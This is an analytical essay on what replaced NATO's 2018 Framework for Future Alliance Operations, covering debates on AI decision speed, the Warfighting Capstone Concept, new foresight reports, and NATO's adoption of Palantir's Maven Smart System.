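A second objection is that speed can be dangerous even when the software works. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Kunertova (2026) argues that AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation. Having less time makes it harder for people to think, and large amounts of poor data can leave commanders more confused. Complex systems also have what she calls "normal accidents", failures that arise from their complexity, which can be hard to tell from enemy interference.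 If a warning network goes blank during a crisis, officers may have only minutes to decide whether the cause is a software fault or the start of an attack.

Some of her findings are more reassuring. She concludes that AI creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability, and that using it does not in itself make nuclear war more likely. In a workshop scenario where a mass of AI-enabled drones attacked the Baltic region, participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to physical strikes, and thought a nuclear response politically unacceptable. Like the Framework, her study relied on expert discussion and imagined scenarios, which cannot show how likely such crises are. The participants also had more time to choose diplomacy than officers would have in a real attack.

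The time AI can save is also limited, because NATO's governments take major decisions by consensus and faster software does not make them agree. If, for example, staff needed ten hours to analyse a crisis and governments needed forty to approve a response, cutting the analysis to one hour would shorten the whole process from fifty hours to forty-one, or by 18 percent. The commanders' argument is therefore much stronger for a battery commander who already has permission to fire than for the Alliance as a whole.

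The best reply to the critics is that NATO often cannot choose how much time it has. If a missile will land in six minutes, a slow headquarters loses the chance to decide. If software cuts the analysis from five minutes to one, the commander has five minutes to think instead of one. AI should also be compared with a real staff, which is tired, short of time and overloaded with data, and which makes mistakes too. On this view, AI in the observing and orienting stages protects human judgement.

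This is a good argument for AI that gathers and analyses information, and for automatic defence against incoming missiles. But it depends on leaders using the time they gain to think. The commanders' advice to outpace the adversary encourages leaders to act sooner instead, and if both sides do that, they lose the extra time.

Kunertova recommends that governments agree in advance on what would trigger a response, and delegate authority to commanders for cases where time is short. People would still make the decision, but earlier and under less pressure. This suits missile defence, where governments can describe the threat beforehand, better than attacks on the ground, where nobody can know in advance which civilians will be near the target.

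## What replaced the Framework, and what became of its proposals on AI?

NATO never published a third edition of the Framework. At the end of the 2018 edition, the commanders promised a new Strategic Foresight Analysis in 2021 and a new Framework in 2022. NATO Allied Command Transformation published the analysis two years late, as *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2023), where it called the gap "six years of hiatus".

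ACT does not seem to have explained this publicly, but the likely reason is that it had another long-term document to write. In January 2019, ten months after the commanders finished the Framework, General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Military Committee that NATO needed a concept to guide how its forces develop. *Ensuring Stability in North America and the Euro-Atlantic Region* (Molmer, Barker and colleagues, 2022) compares his proposal to a concept that the US forces already had. ACT started work on the NATO concept that year. In 2020 the foresight team changed its own programme to fit the new concept's timetable, according to ACT's foresight page. That left little time for a new Framework, and there was little need for one because both documents would have had the same readers.

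### The Warfighting Capstone Concept

The result was the NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept, which looks ahead to 2040 and has much more authority than the Framework. The North Atlantic Council had only noted the Military Committee's advice on the Framework's first edition. The Committee and the Council both agreed to the new concept, defence ministers endorsed it, and heads of state and government affirmed it at their Brussels summit in June 2021 (Ellison, *Mastering the Fundamentals*, 2021).

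The public version is a brochure, in which NATO (2023) sets out five aims for the development of forces:

- **Cognitive superiority:** understanding the situation, NATO's adversaries and NATO itself.
- **Layered resilience:** absorbing shocks and fighting on, with civilian as well as military support.
- **Influence and power projection:** shaping events in NATO's favour and forcing hard choices on adversaries.
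- **Cross-domain command:** preparing commanders to act quickly on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.
- **Integrated multi-domain defence:** protecting the Alliance against threats from any of these.

Much of this is familiar from the Framework. Resilience was already one of its five qualities, and cognitive superiority is a more ambitious name for awareness. NATO still wants to "out-pace" its adversaries, and Ellison still puts the art of command first. The main difference is that a separate plan, the Warfare Development Agenda, turns the concept into projects, whereas the Framework left that work to whoever chose to take it up. Molmer and colleagues count ten initial projects, some of which will not be complete until 2040.

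### The new foresight reports

ACT revived its foresight work in 2022 and planned a two-year cycle of paired reports, as before. The first, the 2023 SFA, draws on workshops and other meetings with 800 participants. ACT identified 170 trends and grouped the most relevant under seven "drivers of change", such as climate breakdown and competition for resources.

The second report, the Future Operating Environment 2024, was to cover the military problems that follow from these trends. ACT was still working on it in mid-2024, according to its summary of a conference in Helsinki (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2024). The report was probably complete by October 2025, when ACT's deputy commander, General Aurelio Colagrande, presented it at a conference in Rome as one of the command's two flagship foresight products (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026). NATO does not appear to have published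 it. ACT had announced in *Charting NATO's Strategic Course* that it would support classified analysis (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2023).

Neither report gives advice on what forces should be and do, which was the Framework's main purpose. That task has passed to the Future Force Study, which ACT began in 2024, working closely with ACO. ACT describes a method that starts much as the Framework did, by identifying future problems and then the qualities a force needs to solve them. But ACT then used two war games to narrow the list of qualities, and is running computer simulations to compare possible forces. The results are meant to feed into the NDPP.

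Simulation is better than relying on group discussion because it can show that a popular idea fails, though only under the modellers' assumptions. *From Observations to Options* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2026) also acknowledges trade-offs, including one between peacetime efficiency and the ability to adapt in war, which the Framework left unresolved in its advice on supply.

| Document | Looks ahead to | What the public can read |
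|---|---|---|
| Warfighting Capstone Concept (2021) | 2040 | A brochure and articles |
| Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023 | 2043 | The report |
| Future Operating Environment 2024 | Not announced | Descriptions of its purpose |
| Future Force Study (since 2024) | Not announced | The method and some early themes |

On a two-year cycle, another SFA would have been due in 2025. ACT was still using the 2023 edition at its conference that October, and its foresight page mentioned no newer one in mid-2026.

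### What the successors say about AI

The Capstone Concept brochure does not mention AI, though it calls for "fully data-enabled" forces, advanced analytics and better use of emerging technologies. The full concept may be more specific. In an article introducing the concept, NATO (2021) warned that lethal autonomous weapons would probably challenge ethical and legal norms, and asked what mix of advanced equipment and cheap, expendable drones would be right. Both issues were still unresolved three years after the Framework.

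The 2023 SFA says far more about AI, and one of its seven drivers is "The Age of AI". As in the Framework, ACT expected early adopters to gain an advantage in command and decision-making, 3D printing to shorten supply chains, and AI to automate equipment maintenance.

The largest change is that ACT now considers AI mostly in combination with other technologies. The Framework's technology annex describes AI as one of twelve separate technologies, while the SFA is mostly about what happens when technologies combine, which ACT calls convergence. One example is a manufacturing system that uses 3D printing, machine learning and robots to make whatever forces need at short notice. Convergence also makes forecasting harder, because a technology that looks harmless alone may be dangerous when combined with another.

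Generative AI, which produces text and images, is new. ACT expected it to make disinformation cheap enough to create "confusion at scale" and to fill the information environment with unreliable data. Defenders would need AI of their own, and their countermeasures would take longer and longer to deploy. Unreliable data is a serious problem for the Framework's plan to detect crises early by combining data from many sources, including social media.

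ACT also filled the Framework's most serious gap by warning that the speed and opacity of automated systems, and the lack of human oversight, make escalation more likely. Software might blame a state for an attack and trigger a crisis before leaders could intervene. ACT lists this among the "potential strategic shocks" of the next twenty years. It does not say how NATO should reconcile the warning with its wish to outpace adversaries.

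The Framework's list of uses for AI in each area of military work disappeared. ACT designed the SFA to concentrate on risks and may have put practical proposals in the unpublished report. The public can therefore read more about the dangers of AI than in 2018, but less about how NATO's commanders want forces to use it.

### Maven: in service

The Framework's most specific AI proposal was to fuse intelligence from many sources into a common picture, and NATO now has software for this. On 25 March 2025, NATO finalised a contract with the American company Palantir for a version of the Maven Smart System, DefenseScoop reported. NATO took six months to go from stating the requirement to acquiring the system.

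Maven connects command systems that used to be separate, so that staff can search and analyse their data together. Staff can apply different AI models to the data, including some from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the project, said in a 2026 speech that his team had connected 15 systems in under a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. Military staff also build their own applications on the platform. David said in the speech that there were just under 50, but on 30 June he wrote that there had been more than 50 in 2025 alone, Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*.

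The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, and NATO's security board cleared it for the classified network. The announcement, republished as NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), says that Maven met all of ACO's requirements and that staff may use it for missions as well as exercises. "Technical" capability did not mean that every headquarters had the system yet. According to Janes, the headquarters at Brunssum in the Netherlands had it by March 2026, when the one in Norfolk expected it in April or May. In June, NATO still described installation across ACO's subordinate headquarters as a future step.

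These facts show that Maven is in service, but not whether it improves decisions. Most of the figures come from the project's own director. NATO has published no comparison of how quickly or accurately staff worked before and after they had Maven.

The Framework also called for target lists to be produced fast enough to hit moving targets. The clearest example so far is from the United States. AFCEA cites reports that the American version of Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each target, since many may have worked in parallel and planners may have chosen some targets long before. In NATO, David's team is working to connect a "multinational sensor-shooter kill chain", which would link the sensors that find a target to the weapons that strike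 it, across several countries.

Allies disagree about depending on an American company for this. The Dutch House of Representatives has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and the French army has tested its own AI command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise. Poland, by contrast, has signed a contract for Maven (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 30 November 2026). David answers critics that NATO owns its version of Maven and keeps the data on its own servers. This protects the data, but NATO would still need Palantir's engineers for the underlying software.

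### Exercises, autonomous systems and logistics

Other proposals are mostly still being tested. The Framework proposed using AI to support war games and simulations. During Steadfast Deterrence, an exercise that ended in May 2026, the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tested Maven for writing parts of the scenario and generating the fictional enemy's responses. NATO Allied Command Transformation is running a related project in 2026, AI in Audacious Training, to help the teams that design and control exercises. If it works, staff could practise against an opponent that reacts to what they do rather than one that follows a script written months earlier.

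Autonomous systems are at a similar stage. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Allied Foresight Conference to Turn Future Insight into Alliance Advantage* (2026), ACT's Task Force X-Baltic project has demonstrated how they can help to watch the sea and protect undersea infrastructure. This is close to the Framework's idea of collecting information with cheap autonomous devices. Another ACT project, LCI-X, is testing defences against drones. Both are trials under NATO's own command, so they do not show how many autonomous systems individual members have in service.

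The Framework had more ideas for AI in logistics than in any other area, but they have led to fewer visible results. In *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability*, NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) reports that NATO and its members already use a system for air-to-air refuelling and a database of maritime availability. ACT introduces both as practical digital tools, without mentioning AI. Both fall far short of the autonomous repair and driverless deliveries that the commanders imagined. Those proposals also need new machines, most of which members would have to buy, whereas NATO could buy Maven once for its own headquarters.

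### Did the Framework cause any of this?

The best evidence of the Framework's influence is ACT's background to the 2023 SFA, which describes the Capstone Concept as built on the earlier foresight reports and the 2018 Framework. But ACT misnames the Framework there as the "Future Framework of Allied Operations", which suggests that staff may no longer have consulted it often.

Other accounts of the Capstone Concept's origins give the Framework less credit or none. Molmer and colleagues trace the concept to Dunford's proposal and its American model. In an article of November 2023, ACT itself credits the SFA series. Ellison, who worked at ACT's headquarters as a contractor, calls the Capstone Concept "the first" of NATO's efforts to make the development of its forces coherent, although ACT had by then produced two editions of the Framework. The similarities between the documents do not prove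 that the concept drew on the Framework, because ideas such as outpacing the enemy were common in Western armed forces, and people at ACT could have carried them from one project to the next without consulting the Framework again.

Few later documents cite the Framework. The list of changes to *AJP-5*, NATO's planning doctrine, mentions alignment with the Capstone Concept but not with the Framework. An academic article, *Strategic Foresight in NATO and Strategic Commands*, examines the Framework as one of three NATO foresight methods, which shows that scholars took an interest in it but not that planners used it.

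The Framework probably did not lead to NATO's purchase of Maven. The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017, before the Framework's second edition came out, and NATO defined its own requirement in about September 2024. By then NATO could adopt a system its largest member already used. The Framework may have made some officers more receptive to Maven, but NATO would very likely have bought it anyway. The Framework's influence on what individual members bought is harder to judge, because NATO sets its planning priorities through a classified process.

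Drones are the strongest evidence that the Framework's good advice had little effect. In 2018 the commanders urged forces to exploit unmanned and autonomous systems and to monitor the threat from them. Seven years later, the closing panel of ACT's conference in Rome concluded that NATO "was still caught unprepared for the scale and speed of unmanned systems". *What foresight does NATO need?* (Bressan, 2025) recommends that the Alliance invest in understanding how successful foresight is linked to decisions, which suggests that NATO cannot yet trace what happened to documents like the Framework.

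### A threat the Framework missed

The commanders asked for better network monitoring and separately listed AI among emerging threats, but they did not consider that AI might carry out cyberattacks. ACT briefly made that connection in 2023, writing that AI could "inflict more devastating cyberattacks". By December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had tested models that could break into hardened simulated networks unaided. A real military network with alert defenders would probably be harder to enter. But NATO has more to lose from a single break-in than it did in 2018, because Maven combines data that NATO used to keep in separate systems.
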